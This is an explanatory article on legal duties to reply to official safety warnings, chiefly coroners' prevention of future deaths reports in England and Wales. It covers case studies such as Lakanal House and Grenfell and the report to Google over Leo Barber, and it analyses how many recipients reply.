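# Mandatory response duties for official safety warnings and recommendations

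## What a response duty is and how it is meant to work

A response duty is a legal or formal obligation to answer an official warning or recommendation in writing by a deadline, but not to do what it asks. The issuer is typically a coroner or an accident investigator, and the recipient is whoever the issuer addresses, such as a hospital, a ministry or a railway company. In England and Wales, recipients must answer the prevention of future deaths (PFD) reports that coroners send them. In the United States, recipients must in some cases answer transport accident investigators. A similar rule, called comply or explain, requires the recipient either to do what the issuer asks or to give reasons for not doing it.

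All of these duties exist because the people who find a danger often have no power to order anyone to remove it, and may never learn what became of their warning. *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Australian state of Victoria came to adopt such a duty. A succession of public inquiries had complained that organisations ignored coroners' recommendations. The state government responded by requiring organisations, from November 2009, to reply in writing within three months of receiving a recommendation.

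Kirton-Darling (2023), in *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*, argues against giving coroners in England and Wales the power to order remedies, partly because of the separation of powers and partly because an inquest examines only one death, on whatever evidence the participants bring. In one of Kirton-Darling's cases, Kane Sparham-Price, a young man who had grown up in care, died on the day that the payday lender Wonga lawfully emptied his bank account to recover part of a debt. The coroner suggested to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that lenders should have to leave a minimum sum in an account, such as £10. The regulator, which had probably not given evidence at the inquest, replied with several reasons why this would be unworkable, including privacy, and described what it had already done. An order would have imposed an untested remedy on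 a whole industry, whereas the duty to reply led the regulator to explain its objections.

A response duty differs from a duty to act, a duty to report incidents and a voluntary reply. A recipient who refuses a recommendation and explains why has complied in full with a response duty, whereas a recipient who carries on with a dangerous job after a safety inspector orders it to stop has broken the law. A duty to report incidents requires an organisation to tell the authority what it knows, while a response duty starts when the authority tells the organisation what it has found. A voluntary reply may contain the same words as a compulsory one, but an organisation breaks no rule by not sending it. Queensland is a borderline case because it has a formal obligation that is not set by statute. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, the Coroners Act does not oblige the government to respond to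 coroners' recommendations, but an administrative arrangement requires the relevant agencies to report publicly on their response.

### The parts of a duty

How much a response duty can achieve depends on eight parts, and a given duty may lack several. The table lists them alongside Victoria's rule. The entries on assessment and consequences are based on the practice described in the Coroners Court of Victoria's *Recommendations Report* (2025).

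| Part | What it settles | Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whose warnings need an answer | Coroners |
| Trigger | Which statements start the clock | A recommendation in the written findings on a death |
| Named recipient | Who must answer | Public statutory authorities and entities; ministers are exempt |
| Deadline | How long they have | Three months |
| Required content | What counts as an answer | A statement of what action, if any, the organisation has taken |
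| Publication | Who else can read it | The court must post replies online beside the findings |
| Assessment | Who judges the reply | The court sorts replies by whether the recipient accepts the recommendation |
| Consequences | What follows silence or refusal | The court counts overdue replies in its report |

Small choices in these rows matter a good deal. When the trigger is a recommendation, it names a remedy, so an outsider can check the reply against it. A coroner in England and Wales instead states a concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient, which respects the recipient's expertise but makes the reply harder for anyone else to judge. Systems differ even more in how they assess replies. American transport investigators publicly grade the replies they receive. A coroner in England and Wales has no power to pursue a vague or missing reply. The Chief Coroner's *Reports to prevent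 future deaths (PFDs)* says that asking for more detail would exceed the coroner's powers.

### From a reply to action

The duty to reply in writing is meant to make buildings and hospitals safer indirectly, by prompting other actions. Someone senior has to read the warning in order to sign the reply. The organisation has to decide what it will do, because the reply must contain a decision. Publication then lets outsiders see that decision and hold the organisation to it.

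There is some evidence that recipients feel this pressure. Sutherland and colleagues surveyed organisations that had received recommendations from Victorian coroners, and asked why they had accepted and implemented 60 of them. As one would expect, respondents cited preventing injury or death as an important reason for 56 of the 60. They also cited the reputational implications of not acting for 37, and the knowledge that a reply was mandatory and would appear online for 31. Respondents were reporting their organisations' own motives and could rate several reasons as important, so the figures cannot show how many would have acted without the duty.

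The process can also fail at every step, as it did after a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, that killed six people. The September 2024 report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated the much deadlier London fire of June 2017, describes what happened to the Lakanal coroner's warning. On 28 March 2013 the coroner wrote to Eric Pickles, the Secretary of State responsible for building regulations. She called Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in buildings, "a most difficult document to use", and recommended a review to make it clear, particularly on how fire spreads over the outside of a building. The rules at the time already required a reply, and Pickles sent one on 20 May, 53 days later.

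The letter went to the top of the department and received a prompt answer, but it is doubtful that any minister absorbed the warning. Officials attached the letter to their advice for the junior minister, Don Foster, without summarising its recommendations on the guidance, and the inquiry was not sure that he read it. In the advice, they attributed the coroner's criticism to confused expert evidence. They also proposed a review she had not asked for, of the guidance given to members of self-certification schemes, such as window installers. Foster's successor did not believe that anyone had ever shown him the letter.

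The department replied, as required, without clearly deciding whether to accept the coroner's recommendations. Pickles promised a new edition of the guidance, due in 2016 or 2017 after a general review, but did not make clear whether he accepted or rejected the recommendations. He later thought he had accepted the main one, but in June 2014 an official told the next junior minister that the department had rejected it. A senior official's understanding was that it "was not absolutely accepted or absolutely rejected".

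Nobody inside the department, let alone outside it, could then hold it to its promise. It had no procedure for recording coroners' recommendations or tracking progress on them. In 2015 officials folded the work into a wider review that would run until 2019, and did not tell ministers that this departed from what the coroner had been led to expect. They were working under a "one in, one out" policy, later tightened to two and then three out, which required cuts in existing regulation to offset anything new. Officials thought the policy covered building regulations. Pickles told the inquiry that this was a "ludicrous" reading, but the inquiry found that the documents supported the officials. In November 2016 the fire minister wrote to remind a colleague in the department of the commitment, but the colleague apparently did not ask to see the coroner's letter. When Grenfell Tower burned, the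 department had not yet published even the discussion paper that was to open the review.

The inquiry concluded that the department missed lessons that might have made the rules clearer and more robust before Grenfell Tower was refurbished. It acknowledged that some features of Lakanal House were not directly relevant to Grenfell Tower, and that nobody can say a better answer in 2013 would have prevented the later fire.

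A published reply can still fail to address the concern that prompted it. Kirton-Darling describes the answer to a PFD report on Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died because of mould in his home. One of the coroner's concerns was that once a tenant had brought a legal claim over disrepair, housing associations waited for the tenant's agreement before fixing it. The housing department pointed to existing guidance and to a letter it had sent to housing associations. It then cited another letter, in which the minister addressed tenants' lawyers rather than landlords and asked them to direct their clients to an ombudsman. Nobody formally reviews replies to PFD reports, so the matter ended there as far as the inquest was concerned.

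For the Grenfell inquiry's own recommendations, the British government has since built something closer to the missing tracking system. The dashboard of *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) lists each recommendation, its owner, the government's response, and whether the government accepted it in full or only in principle. The *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (2026) followed in September, and another is due in December. These make a broken promise much easier to spot, though the government is reporting on its own progress.

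### Answering and being held to account

The definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, offers a useful test of how much accountability a duty to reply creates. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In practice, the actor informs the forum, the two debate the actor's conduct, and the forum judges it.

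A bare response duty supplies only the relationship, the obligation and the explanation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which later restates the same sequence, calls this first step "answerability". There is no debate if the issuer cannot ask a follow-up question, and no judgement if nobody assesses the reply. By Bovens's standard, a bare response duty is not accountability. He acknowledges that some scholars would call reporting and debate sufficient, but he argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information".

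That verdict is less severe than it sounds, because Bovens defines consequences broadly. They may be informal, such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament applies the pressure instead, through ministers. An issuer without enforcement powers could work the same way, provided somebody with influence reads the replies.

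Publishing a reply does not guarantee scrutiny, because it may be nobody's job to read it. Bovens argues that transparency falls short of accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. For PFD reports, Kirton-Darling looks to bereaved families, charities and the media to scrutinise replies. A coroner he interviewed wrote long, detailed reports partly so that families could challenge an inadequate response, adding that "if you have got some vague nonsense, you get vague nonsense back". This can work, but it makes the strength of the duty depend on whether a family has the time, money and stamina to pursue a government department.

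Bovens's framework also helps explain the choice of recipient. So many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for the result, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. People also arrive and leave before decisions take effect, as four successive junior ministers did between the Lakanal letter and the Grenfell fire. Addressing the organisation avoids the problem of turnover, because the organisation remains when its staff leave. Addressing a senior individual makes it more likely that somebody feels responsible now. A duty can do both by binding the organisation and requiring a named executive to sign the response.

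Bovens's concept of accountability does not fit response duties perfectly. It concerns conduct that has already happened, while much of a reply to a safety warning concerns what the recipient will do next. The recipient can account for a promised action only once the date set for it has passed. A duty that ends with a single letter therefore ends before anyone can ask the most important question, which is whether the recipient kept its promise.

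### Reply, promise and result

Discussions of response duties often fail to distinguish between a reply, a promise of action and a reduction in the risk of harm. The Victorian court's figures show a large gap between the first two. Coroners made 381 recommendations between September 2023 and December 2024, and by the time of the report the court had received replies to 367 of them (96%). Recipients accepted 211 in full, or 55% of the 381. They accepted another 56 in part or proposed an alternative, rejected 19, and said that 81 were still under consideration.

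Sutherland, Kemp and Studdert (2016), in *Mandatory responses to public health and safety recommendations issued by coroners*, read the replies to 282 recommendations from the first three years of Victoria's scheme. Most replies arrived on time and were signed by a senior manager, but 56% contained no explicit statement that the organisation had acted or would act. This ambiguity was strongly associated with a failure to implement the recommendation.

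A promise to act can reduce harm only if the organisation follows through, and even then the remedy might be the wrong one. In the 2014 survey, only 45 of 90 recipient organisations believed that the recommendations they had received would be effective in preventing death and injury. Repeated warnings are another sign of trouble. *A thematic analysis of the prevention of future deaths reports in healthcare* (Leary et al., 2021) examined 710 PFD reports and found 36 in which the coroner expressed concern at having to write to the same organisation again about the same or similar problems.

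Harm can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the reply. After Kane Sparham-Price's death, the coroner proposed a £10 minimum. The regulator gave its reasons against it, so a tally of accepted recommendations would count the coroner's report as a failure. Wonga collapsed in 2018, four years after he died. The Economist wrote at the time that his death had come to symbolise all that was wrong with payday lending. It is hard to say how much the coroner's report had to do with the collapse, if anything.

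## How coroners' reports in England and Wales require a reply

A coroner in England and Wales is a judge who investigates deaths. A coroner must investigate when there is reason to suspect that a death was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in custody or other state detention (Durran, 2024, *Insights from the Chief Coroner of England and Wales*). Alexia Durran, Chief Coroner since May 2024, leads and trains the other coroners. Some investigations end in an inquest, a public hearing that must establish who died, when, where and how. The question of how the person died usually takes up most of the hearing.

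The law forbids coroners and juries to express an opinion on anything beyond those questions and the details needed to register the death. 39 Essex Chambers' *Inquests a guide to the essentials* (2022) sets out this rule and its one exception, which allows the coroner to write a PFD report. Investigating one death can reveal a danger to other people, and the coroner may be the first official to notice it. PFD reports are still a small part of coroners' work. In 2025 coroners recorded 39,100 inquest conclusions, according to the official *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026), and issued 654 PFD reports, about one for every 60 conclusions.

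### From jury riders to a duty

The office of coroner dates from at least 1194, according to *Death and Taxes* (2023), a lecture by Thomas Teague, then Chief Coroner. Coroners began as collectors of royal revenue, but by the nineteenth century the inquest had become a place where ordinary people could criticise the authorities. In January 1847 an inquest at the Galway workhouse considered the death of Mary Commons, who had starved during the Irish famine. The jury tried to find the prime minister, Lord John Russell, guilty of her wilful murder. The coroner refused the verdict and made the jury adopt milder wording that still condemned government policy.

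Coroners and inquest juries could once attach a rider to a verdict, meaning a recommendation intended to prevent similar deaths. The Lord Chancellor's Coroners (Amendment) Rules 1980 abolished riders from 1 June 1980. Instead, a coroner who believed that somebody should act could report the matter to a person or authority with the power to act. Rule 43 of the Coroners Rules 1984 kept this arrangement. Reporting was optional and allowed only to prevent deaths similar to the one under investigation, and the rule did not require the recipient to reply.

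The duty to reply predates the present law. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Reports and Responses under Rule 43 of the Coroners Rules* (2013), from 17 July 2008 an amended Rule 43 required recipients to respond within 56 days and let coroners report on dangers unlike the one that had caused the death. The Lakanal House coroner wrote to Eric Pickles under this version. Coroners could choose whether to report until 25 July 2013, when Schedule 5, paragraph 7 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 came into force and required them to report whenever its conditions are met. The 2013 reform therefore changed coroners' duties more than recipients'. The Chief Coroner's *Guidance No.5* (2013) explained the purpose of the reports in terms of what a bereaved family wants to be able to say about a death: "at least it shouldn't happen to somebody else".

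### When a coroner must report

Paragraph 7 of the 2009 Act sets two conditions. The investigation must have revealed something that makes the coroner concerned about present or future "circumstances creating a risk of other deaths". The coroner must also believe that somebody should act to prevent those circumstances or reduce the risk.

The first condition is easy to meet. The Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a chapter of the Bench Book for coroners, calls the threshold "relatively low". The danger need not have caused the death, and the coroner may have learned of it before the hearing. After the Grenfell Tower fire, for example, the coroner reported concerns about the mental health of survivors and others affected.

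The second condition depends on the coroner's own judgement, and a case about a death in prison shows how much discretion this gives coroners. Nile Dillon, a prisoner at HMP Stocken in Rutland, had asthma and serious allergies. On the evening of 24 March 2018 he rang his cell bell because he was struggling to breathe. The only officer on duty for the wing's 206 prisoners came quickly but stayed outside the cell, wrongly believing that three officers had to be present to go in. Colleagues arrived about eight minutes later. Dillon died that evening, although the inquest jury found that any delay in starting resuscitation had not affected the outcome.

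His family wanted a PFD report because some officers had no first aid training and the prison's healthcare department closed at 5 pm on the day he died. The coroner declined, describing first aid training for everyone and 24-hour healthcare as "ideal world scenarios". She was more worried that officers did not know when to enter a cell or call a medical emergency code. She asked the prison to write to her within 56 days about introducing spot checks on what officers knew, and warned that she would be inclined to issue a report if it refused without good reason. The Ministry of Justice replied 43 days later that the checks would begin in January 2022.

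Dillon's brother asked the High Court to overturn her decision. Three judges dismissed the claim in *Diarra Dillion, R (on the application of) v HM Assistant Coroner* (Simler, Farbey and Teague, 2022). They held that a coroner must form the opinion rationally, but that different coroners could reasonably reach opposite opinions on the same facts without either being wrong. They also held that a coroner may consider a commitment to act, what is practically achievable, and whether there is a realistic prospect that the recipient will act on a report, including whether it has the resources.

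This makes the duty to report much weaker than the word "must" suggests. The coroner's informal request at Stocken got a quick result, but it carried no statutory duty to reply, and only PFD reports and the replies to them go into the Chief Coroner's public database. The point about resources is more awkward, because the public has a strong interest in a written statement that a recipient cannot afford to remove a danger, yet the coroner may lawfully decide not to ask for one. The judges thought that coroners would thwart the procedure if they did not apply it realistically. That is a fair objection to demanding the impossible, but the recipient of a PFD report only has to reply, and it can reply that it does not have the money.

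Organisations may also avoid a report by acting early. Coroners may hear from a likely recipient about what it has changed since the death, but they do not have to, and they should not prolong an inquest to gather evidence for a report. If the recipient has already dealt with the danger, the conditions for a report are no longer met. Some of the effect of PFD reports may therefore come before anyone writes one, which makes that effect hard to measure by counting reports and replies.

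### The recipient and the reply

Coroners must address each report to somebody who, in their view, might have the power to deal with the danger. When the report is going to an organisation, the Chief Coroner's Bench Book advises coroners to look for somebody senior enough to have that power. If a hospital has already fixed a problem that other hospitals may share, the coroner can write to a national body instead. Coroners should usually send reports within 10 working days of the end of the inquest, though no statute sets a limit. They can report before the inquest ends if the danger is urgent.

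The recipient then has 56 days from the date on which the coroner sends the report. The coroner may extend this period, even after it has run out. Under Regulation 29(3) of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013, the reply must contain one of two things:

- details of any action taken or proposed, with a timetable; or
- an explanation of why the recipient proposes no action.

The first option includes action by "any other person", "whether in response to the report or otherwise". A hospital can therefore reply by describing a change that it made a year before the coroner wrote, or one that its regulator made. This is sensible if the aim is to find out whether the danger still exists, but it means that a reply that lists completed actions is not evidence that the coroner's report led to any of them.

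The timetable requirement covers action already taken as well as action still to come, so a recipient relying on existing measures should give dates for those too. Until recently, recipients had little help with this. An older version of the Chief Coroner's chapter said there was no template for replies, but the Chief Coroner now publishes one.

### Copies, redaction and publication

The coroner must send copies of the report and the reply to the Chief Coroner and to any "interested persons" who the coroner thinks should have them. Interested persons are people and organisations with a formal right to take part in the inquest, such as the family. Since April 2026, coroners have had to wait until the 56 days and any extension are over, then send the Chief Coroner everything together. If a reply is missing, they send what they have. The Chief Coroner publishes a list of non-responders every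 six months.

The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* says that the coroner's report and the reply normally go online. It cites open justice and the need for outsiders to spot patterns and for "any promises of change to be enforced", although nobody in the system has the power to enforce them.

Only the Chief Coroner may redact documents for publication. The Chief Coroner's office usually removes the names of everyone except the person who died, along with contact details and case reference numbers. It also removes little-known information that could help someone cause a death. If redaction would make a document impossible to follow, or could not make it safe, the Chief Coroner may withhold it and publish a short notice instead. Anyone can still ask the local coroner for the original, and the coroner decides whether to release it.

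### Concerns without remedies

Coroners must leave the remedy to the recipient, even when they are sure what it should be. The Bench Book quotes a 1996 judgment in support of this rule. Coroners may propose a review of an organisation's training, for example, but may not suggest what the review should conclude. Durran (2025), in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, complains that the press regularly gets this wrong and that news stories about coroners' "recommendations" give the public unrealistic expectations.

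Coroners were often more specific in the past. After a train killed a lookout for a railway maintenance team in Leeds, the coroner asked Northern Rail to consider giving drivers more training on when to sound the horn and fitting forward-facing cameras in its cabs. As the Ministry of Justice recorded in 2013, the company replied that it had updated its training and had already fitted cameras to three of its fleets. Anyone could check that reply against each request, which would have been harder if the coroner had expressed only a general concern about how drivers warn people on the track.

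The restriction exists partly because coroners are generally barred from giving opinions, and PFD reports are only a narrow exception. It also exists because the evidence at an inquest is limited, as the payday lending case showed.

The coroner's role ends once the report has been sent. Lawyers call an official who has completed their task *functus officio*. The coroner therefore cannot withdraw the report, even after realising that it rests on a misunderstanding. The Bench Book treats this as a small matter because a PFD report is not a punishment and requires only a reply. A recipient who thinks the report is unjustified should explain in the reply why it will take no action.

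The 2026 publication policy makes that advice harder to follow. According to the policy, some recipients use their replies to publicly challenge the coroner's decision to issue a report, and the Chief Coroner may decline to publish such replies. Recipients can challenge the decision in court instead. But refusing to act because the danger does not exist is only slightly different from objecting that the report should never have been sent. A mistaken report naming a recipient could therefore appear online without the recipient's correction.

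The other consequence is that coroners cannot pursue poor or missing replies, and even sending a reminder would exceed their powers. If no reply comes, the coroner may write to the bereaved family to explain that the report's recipient has broken the law, as long as the letter expresses no irritation. The coroner may also send the recipient a copy, which the Bench Book notes might produce a late reply. The coroner can forward an inadequate reply to someone who may find it useful, such as a regulator.

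### The report to Google about Leo Barber

Leo Barber was 16 when he died by suicide in November 2023, during a severe mental health crisis. His inquest in south London ended on 18 September 2025. The assistant coroner, Edmund Gritt, found that material Leo had seen online had probably reinforced his decision and so contributed to his death. On 9 October, Gritt sent a PFD report to the managing director of Google UK and Ireland. The published version, *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), leaves out the names of the recipient and the website.

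Gritt was concerned that a child in crisis had been able to reach such material, and that other vulnerable people remained at risk while it was accessible. Leo had registered on the site with his Gmail address and opened it on a phone running Google's Android system.

The second concerned the investigation itself. Under section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can obtain information from online services for a coroner. Gritt had required Ofcom to use this power to get evidence from Google about Leo's online activity, but Google provided nothing. He understood Google's position to be that its American parent held the data and that US law prohibited disclosure. The police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Gritt reasoned that inquests help to prevent deaths, so obstructing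 them creates a risk of more. This is a broad reading of "circumstances creating a risk of other deaths", though the wording seems to allow it.

The coroner wrote that action should be taken and that he believed Google had the power to take it. In keeping with the rules, he did not say what the action should be. He set out what the company's reply had to contain and said it was due by 4 December. He sent copies of the report to Leo's parents, the local child safeguarding body, Ofcom and two police forces.

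Google's legal department replied on 3 December, one day early. The letter, Google's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025), is headed "Confidential" and is now on the judiciary's website. The company expressed sadness at Leo's death but disputed its part in the events. It pointed out that the coroner had not suggested Leo found the site through Google Search, and that only the site's operator decided who could open an account there.

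Google then described what Search already did about suicide and self-harm, including showing helpline information, ranking results for such queries specially, and filtering results for users it knew to be children. These measures are generally relevant, but Google itself said the coroner had not identified Search as the route. Google did not mention Android in its reply, and its only point about Gmail was that the site's operator controlled registration.

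Google was more forthcoming about access to data. It explained that an American company, Google LLC, typically provides its services to British users, and that the US Stored Communications Act bars the company from handing over stored content except in limited circumstances, none of which applied here. It was discussing the problem with Ofcom and the British government. Meanwhile, users could nominate someone to receive parts of their data after their death, police could make requests through agreements with the United States, and relatives could apply for an American court order, for which Google supplies a template.

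This reply is incomplete under Regulation 29(3). The list of Search features partly meets the first option, because existing measures count as action taken. But the letter has no timetable, with no dates for when the measures were introduced, for any change to them, or for an outcome to the talks with Ofcom. It also does not state that Google proposes no further action, as a reader would expect under the second option. The passage on American law does explain why Google would not release the data. For the first concern, however, a reader has to infer a refusal from Google's description of its existing measures and its denial of responsibility for the site.

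Google might answer, perhaps correctly, that the regulation does not require the words "we propose no action" and that it had given its reasons. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether that is right, and Gritt had no power to write back and ask. He could pass the reply to Ofcom, which regulates the company.

The case also shows why the choice of recipient matters. The coroner sent the report to Google UK, while the company that controls the data is in Delaware. The report was valid because the Act requires only that the coroner believe the recipient may have the power to act. But Google UK could still reply that it was not the obstacle.

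### "Judges, not regulators"

Chief Coroners have defended the legal limits on what coroners can do after issuing a report. In his 2023 lecture, the then Chief Coroner acknowledged that many people see a danger in having no effective system for monitoring what PFD reports achieve. He said coroners rightly have no power to monitor replies, "for they are judges, not regulators". Durran repeated the phrase two years later.

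Fairness is a good reason not to let coroners rule on whether a reply is adequate. Simler and colleagues noted in the Dillon case that nobody has a right to be heard on whether a coroner should issue a PFD report, or to call evidence about it. Such an informal process is acceptable when the most it can do is oblige someone to write a reply. If coroners could rule that a reply was inadequate, recipients would reasonably want to bring evidence and experts, and to appeal if they lost. The extra work would fall on a service that Teague described as short of coroners, staff and courtrooms, and inquests already took an average of 31.3 weeks in 2025. Coroners may also lack the expertise to judge a reply. Gritt, for example, expressly took no view on whether American law really prevented Google from releasing the data.

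Critics say the system demands too little of recipients. The law firm TLT accepts that organisations may be best placed to choose their own remedies, but argues that the model often leads to inaction, particularly when a remedy faces political, operational or budgetary obstacles. The magazine Community Living objects that nobody is responsible for checking the replies. Durran concedes that some recipients fail to reply because there is no enforcement mechanism, and she blames the lack of any oversight system for the public pressure on coroners to monitor results.

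Much of this is a disagreement about who should follow up. Coroners are judges, which is a reason to give the work to somebody else. Cowan (2023), in the *New Law Journal*, proposes an independent body to ensure that coroners' recommendations are implemented. But coroners do not make recommendations, so such a body would first have to decide what action would meet the coroner's concern. That takes the kind of expertise that coroners lack, and the body would then be doing much of a regulator's job.

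A more modest check would avoid that problem. Officials can notice that a reply is missing without taking a view on the right remedy, and the Chief Coroner's office already asks every coroner area about missing replies before it publishes its list. The rule against sending a reminder is therefore harder to defend than the rule against judging what a reply says. An official could just as easily check whether a reply that relies on action includes a timetable, and send it back if it doesn't. Google's letter would have failed that test, whatever the merits of its argument about American law.

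## Whether recipients reply and what their replies say

Estimates of how many recipients reply to PFD reports range from fewer than half to nearly all, mainly because they used different sources. Researchers searched the judiciary's website and found many replies missing, while the Chief Coroner asked coroners' offices which replies they had received and found very few missing. Failure to reply now appears to be rare. Unpublished and evasive replies are harder problems, and naming or fining recipients who don't reply would not solve either.

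### Why the figures conflict

The lowest figures come from medical researchers who collected PFD reports on one kind of death. For *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* (2021), Anis, Heneghan and colleagues searched the 3,037 reports on the website from July 2013 to December 2019. They found 113 deaths involving heart or circulatory disease in which the use, or lack, of a drug to prevent blood clots played a part. Coroners can send one report to several recipients, so these 113 reports called for 181 replies. The researchers found 72 (40%) on the website. Recipients had sent 29% of the 181 on time and 11% late. The researchers classed the other 60% as overdue, meaning only that the website had no reply.

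NHS bodies did better than most, with replies online to 60 of 118 requests (51%). The figure was 60% for hospital trusts and 36% for general practices. Anis and colleagues suggest that the rate for general practices may be lower because family doctors do not know about the duty. The website had replies from government bodies to 5 of 17 requests, and from medical societies and royal colleges to none of 7. Some of these groups are too small to rank reliably.

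Dernie, France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, used the same method on 219 reports and found replies to 47% of 360 requests. The remaining recipients either had not replied or had not had their replies published. In mental health, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, reviewed eight studies and found reply rates as low as 58%.

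Baker, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?*, studied 210 replies to 214 PFD reports on mental health deaths. These counts do not mean that 98% of recipients replied, because a report with three recipients calls for three replies. Edwards, Meudell and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, give the study's reply rates as 66% for local authorities and 47% for NHS trusts.

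The official figures are very different from these. Coroners issued 713 PFD reports in 2024, and Durran wrote in September 2025 that 16 of them, about 2%, still had at least one reply outstanding without an extension. She had checked with the coroners' offices, which receive the replies first.

The gap cannot be explained by the fact that the researchers count requests while the Chief Coroner counts reports. If two out of three recipients answer a report, the researchers record two replies and one failure, while the Chief Coroner records the whole report as outstanding. Her method would therefore normally make recipients look worse, but her figure is far better.

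A more likely explanation is that many replies never reached the website. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process*, a reply goes through the coroner's office and then the Chief Coroner's. It can get lost at either handover, or the Chief Coroner can decide to withhold it. Someone searching the website can't tell either case from one in which the recipient never replied.

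The Chief Coroner published the first official list of non-responders on 31 December 2024. Lyp and Minchin, of the law firm Bevan Brittan, wrote that 46 reports on it had gone unanswered and that these made up 15%. But they put the total for 2024 at 681 reports, and 46 is about 7% of that. A full-year total is also too large a denominator, because the list covered only replies due by 13 December, which excludes replies to reports sent after 18 October. If coroners issued their 713 reports evenly through the year, replies to about 570 were due by 13 December, and 46 is roughly 8% of those.

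That 8% dates from before the Chief Coroner had named anyone. The opioid study ended in February 2022 with more than half of the replies missing. If recipients had never sent those replies, they would have had to become much more diligent within a few years, with no new penalty or publicity to prompt them. They may have improved somewhat, but it seems more likely that they sent a large share of the missing replies and the public never saw them.

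Researchers could settle the question fairly easily by taking a sample of reports with no reply online and asking the coroners' offices for the original replies. Neither Anis and colleagues nor Dernie and colleagues did this, so their figures describe only what the public can read and do not establish how many recipients broke the law.

| Source | What it counts | Where the evidence comes from | Without a reply |
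|---|---|---|---|
| Anis and colleagues | Requests to individual recipients, 2013–2019 | Judiciary website | 60% of 181 |
| Dernie and colleagues | Requests to individual recipients, 2013–2022 | Judiciary website | 53% of 360 |
| Lyp and Minchin | Reports on the first official list, December 2024 | Coroners' offices | 46, or about 8% of those due |
| Durran | Reports issued in 2024, as of September 2025 | Coroners' offices, after late replies | 16 of 713 (2%) |

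An unpublished reply still satisfies the recipient's legal duty, and the bereaved family may well have a copy. But other organisations cannot learn from it, and outsiders cannot tell what the recipient promised. In an example from Anis and colleagues, a coroner raised a concern in 2018 about andexanet alfa, a drug that reverses the effect of some anticoagulants during severe bleeding. The body that advises the NHS on treatments later appraised the drug and published guidance in May 2021. The website had no reply from the medicines regulator, so the researchers could not tell whether the coroner's report had influenced the guidance.

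### The list of non-responders

Durran called the list a "badge of dishonour". Each entry names the person who died, the coroner and the recipients, and gives the date the reply was due. Councils, NHS trusts and police forces appear often, and the list also includes the question-and-answer website Quora and the Boomtown music festival.

In August 2026 the Chief Coroner's page showed 25 reports with replies due between 1 January and 13 December 2024, and 12, 9 and 3 for the next three half-years. The last figure comes from the newest list, dated 30 June 2026. The next list is due at the end of December.

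The figure of 25 is puzzling, because Durran had counted only 16 outstanding reports for 2024 almost a year earlier, and late replies should only lower the count. The timing of removals from the page may explain the difference. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2026) say that the office updates the list once it has published the late reply, which can be well after the coroner receives it. Or the office may have fallen behind. Either way, some of the organisations on the page have probably answered.

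The drop from 25 to 3 is not a direct measure of the effect of naming, because the lists cover periods of different lengths and the older ones have had longer to shrink. The first period lasted almost a year, so its 25 entries amount to about 13 per half-year, slightly more than the 12 that followed. But the first list had 46 reports when it came out, or about 24 per half-year, while the newest had 3 within two months of publication. The page therefore understates the improvement, since the fall is steeper when lists are compared at a similar age. According to *Coroners statistics 2025*, coroners issued 8% fewer reports in 2025 than in 2024, which is far too small a decrease to explain the fall.

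Fewer recipients now end up on the list, but it is much harder to show that naming them is the reason. The Chief Coroner began naming recipients throughout England and Wales at the same time, so there is no group of unnamed recipients to compare them with. Durran gave no equivalent count for earlier years, so nobody can check whether the number was already falling.

Other things changed at about the same time. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that the Chief Coroner issued the Bench Book on 1 January 2025, a day after the first list. The Bench Book suggests that coroners send letters about missing replies, and these letters might prompt late replies even if nobody looked at the website. Durran also gave coroners updated contact details for government departments, with help from the Ministry of Justice.

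Sending reports to the right office may have made a big difference. Of the 25 reports still on the page for 2024, coroners had sent ten solely to the Ministry of Justice, its prison and probation service or a prison. None of the 24 entries since then names the ministry, the service or a prison. Some of the ten reports may have gone to the wrong office. Alternatively, officials may have tightened their procedures because they disliked seeing the ministry, which is responsible for coroner policy, listed so often. In that case naming did work, though mainly on one large department that was repeatedly failing to reply.

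The most direct evidence in favour of naming recipients is that Durran received overdue replies after the first list appeared. By August 2026, 21 of the original 46 reports were no longer on the page. But recipients often replied late before there was a list. In the anticoagulant study, more than a quarter of the replies on the website had missed the deadline, and those recipients had replied without being publicly shamed. Replies to some of the 21 reports would presumably have arrived without the list.

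Naming recipients who have not replied takes very little effort and probably hurried some replies along, so it is justified. However, it cannot improve what the replies say. Nobody checks the contents of a reply before removing the recipient from the list, so a recipient can get off it by sending a letter that addresses none of the coroner's concerns.

### What the replies contain

Baker and colleagues read their 210 replies with two rival ideas in mind, organisational learning and "organised irresponsibility". In organisational learning, an institution studies what went wrong and changes. They took the second term from the sociologist Ulrich Beck and used it to describe how fragmented and risk-averse public bodies fail to learn. Their findings were closer to organised irresponsibility.

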